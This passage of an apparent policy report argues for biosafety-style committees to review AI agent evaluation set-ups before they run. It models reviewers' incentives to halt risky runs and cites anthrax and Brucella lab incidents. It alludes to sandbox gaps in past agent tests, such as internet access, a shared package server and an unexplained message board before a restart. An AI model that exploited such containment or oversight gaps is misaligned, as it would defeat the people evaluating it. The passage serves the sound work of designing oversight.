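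| Exempt | Routine work with harmless laboratory strains | Written questions, with no tools for the model |

Under this division, AISI's July tests would have needed the strictest review because their agents had internet access. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs would have needed committee approval because the agents shared a package server. The committee would have had to approve the rebuilt server too, since biologists need new approval when they significantly change an experiment.

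Delay is the main obstacle to pre-run review. Biosafety committees often meet once a month, and an evaluation team that waited a month for each test would fall far behind the models it measures. A laboratory could reduce the delay by approving set-ups instead of individual runs and by keeping two or three trained reviewers on call. The team would still lose some freedom to change a prompt or add a tool at the last minute. This would hamper it when a model behaves unexpectedly and the team wants to investigate immediately, but unreviewed changes are also most dangerous then.

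#### How well the committees work

In 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an American public-health agency, tried to inactivate anthrax bacteria before sending them to less secure laboratories. Their method may have left some bacteria alive, potentially exposing dozens of staff, though nobody fell ill. The agency's investigation found that the main cause was the lack of an approved, written study plan. A reviewer could have asked how the scientists knew their method worked, much as a reviewer at Anthropic could have asked how anyone knew the machines were offline.

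The committees have a mixed record. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. It reported that many committees seldom met, or approved projects with little discussion. The group was a strong critic of the research and had reason to emphasise bad cases, but some committees could not produce proper minutes and had no good excuse for that.

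In a more serious case, a worker at Texas A&M University became infected in 2006 with *Brucella*, a bacterium that can cause long-lasting fever, after cleaning a chamber used in experiments. The university did not report the infection to the CDC as the law required. The infection became public in 2007 because the Sunshine Project had requested the university's records, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Having a committee did not ensure that people reported an accident when doing so might endanger their research.

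Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to publish their committees' minutes. AI companies could not publish full minutes without revealing how to attack their sandboxes, but they could publish how many set-ups a committee reviewed, how many it changed or rejected, and how often managers overruled it. Readers could then spot a committee that was probably doing little, such as one that approved 500 set-ups without changing any.

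It is hard to know how many accidents biosafety committees have prevented. But there is evidence that making researchers write down a plan and defend it to someone else can expose a bad assumption, and that a committee can become a formality if the institution appoints it and nobody inspects it.

### Does independence correct the incentive?

An outside reviewer has no release date to meet, so she has one less reason to let a dangerous run continue. In the stopping formula, her share of the delay, a, would be zero, and so would her threshold for stopping a run. A completely independent reviewer, who loses nothing from a delay and would be blamed for a breach, would therefore have an incentive to stop every run that carried any risk.

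In practice, outside evaluators depend on the company to invite them back, so they are not fully independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued access is worth $4 million to an evaluator in grants and future work. If stopping a run raises her chance of losing that access by 2 percentage points, it costs her $80,000 on average. If a breach she had approved would do $2 million of damage to her reputation, it is in her interest to stop the run only when the chance of a breach exceeds 4%. She is much more cautious than the engineer in the earlier example, whose threshold was 20%, but her threshold is still ten times the company's 0.4%.

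A contract that guaranteed her access for a fixed period could cut the added risk to, say, 0.1 percentage points, which would lower the cost of a halt to $4,000 and her threshold to 0.2%. Funding from other sources helps less if she fears losing access. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, yet it still worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators.

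Outside evaluators sometimes criticize a company they depend on. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's February report, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But an evaluator would strain the relationship far more by stopping an important test the week before a release, because a company can respond to a critical review with a better argument a few months later.

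AISI's July tests are the clearest evidence that independence is not enough. The institute had no model to release, but it kept its old rule on internet access out of habit. An independent committee that approves the same kind of test every month can also start keeping old rules out of habit.

#### Access to what insiders know

Most outsiders also know less than the people who built the test. In an invented example, the evaluation team notices 90% of serious flaws in a set-up but, because of its deadlines, acts on only 30% of those it notices, so it stops 27% of the flawed set-ups. An outsider who notices only half the flaws but acts on 90% of them stops 45%. If she also learned everything the team had noticed, she would stop at least 81%. An outsider's access to staff can therefore matter more than her technical skill.

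Companies can't assume that this information will reach her, because the people who have it may also want the test to start. Before each run, the evaluation team could sign a short statement listing every unexplained event in earlier runs with the same set-up. At OpenAI, such a statement for the 7 July restart should have mentioned the message board. In private interviews, staff could add anything their managers had left out.

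A right to delay a start for 24 hours would let the outside reviewer act on what she learns without a permanent veto. It would give her time to test the sandbox and limit the harm from an overcautious decision. If she still objected after that, an executive could overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the board and the internal auditors.
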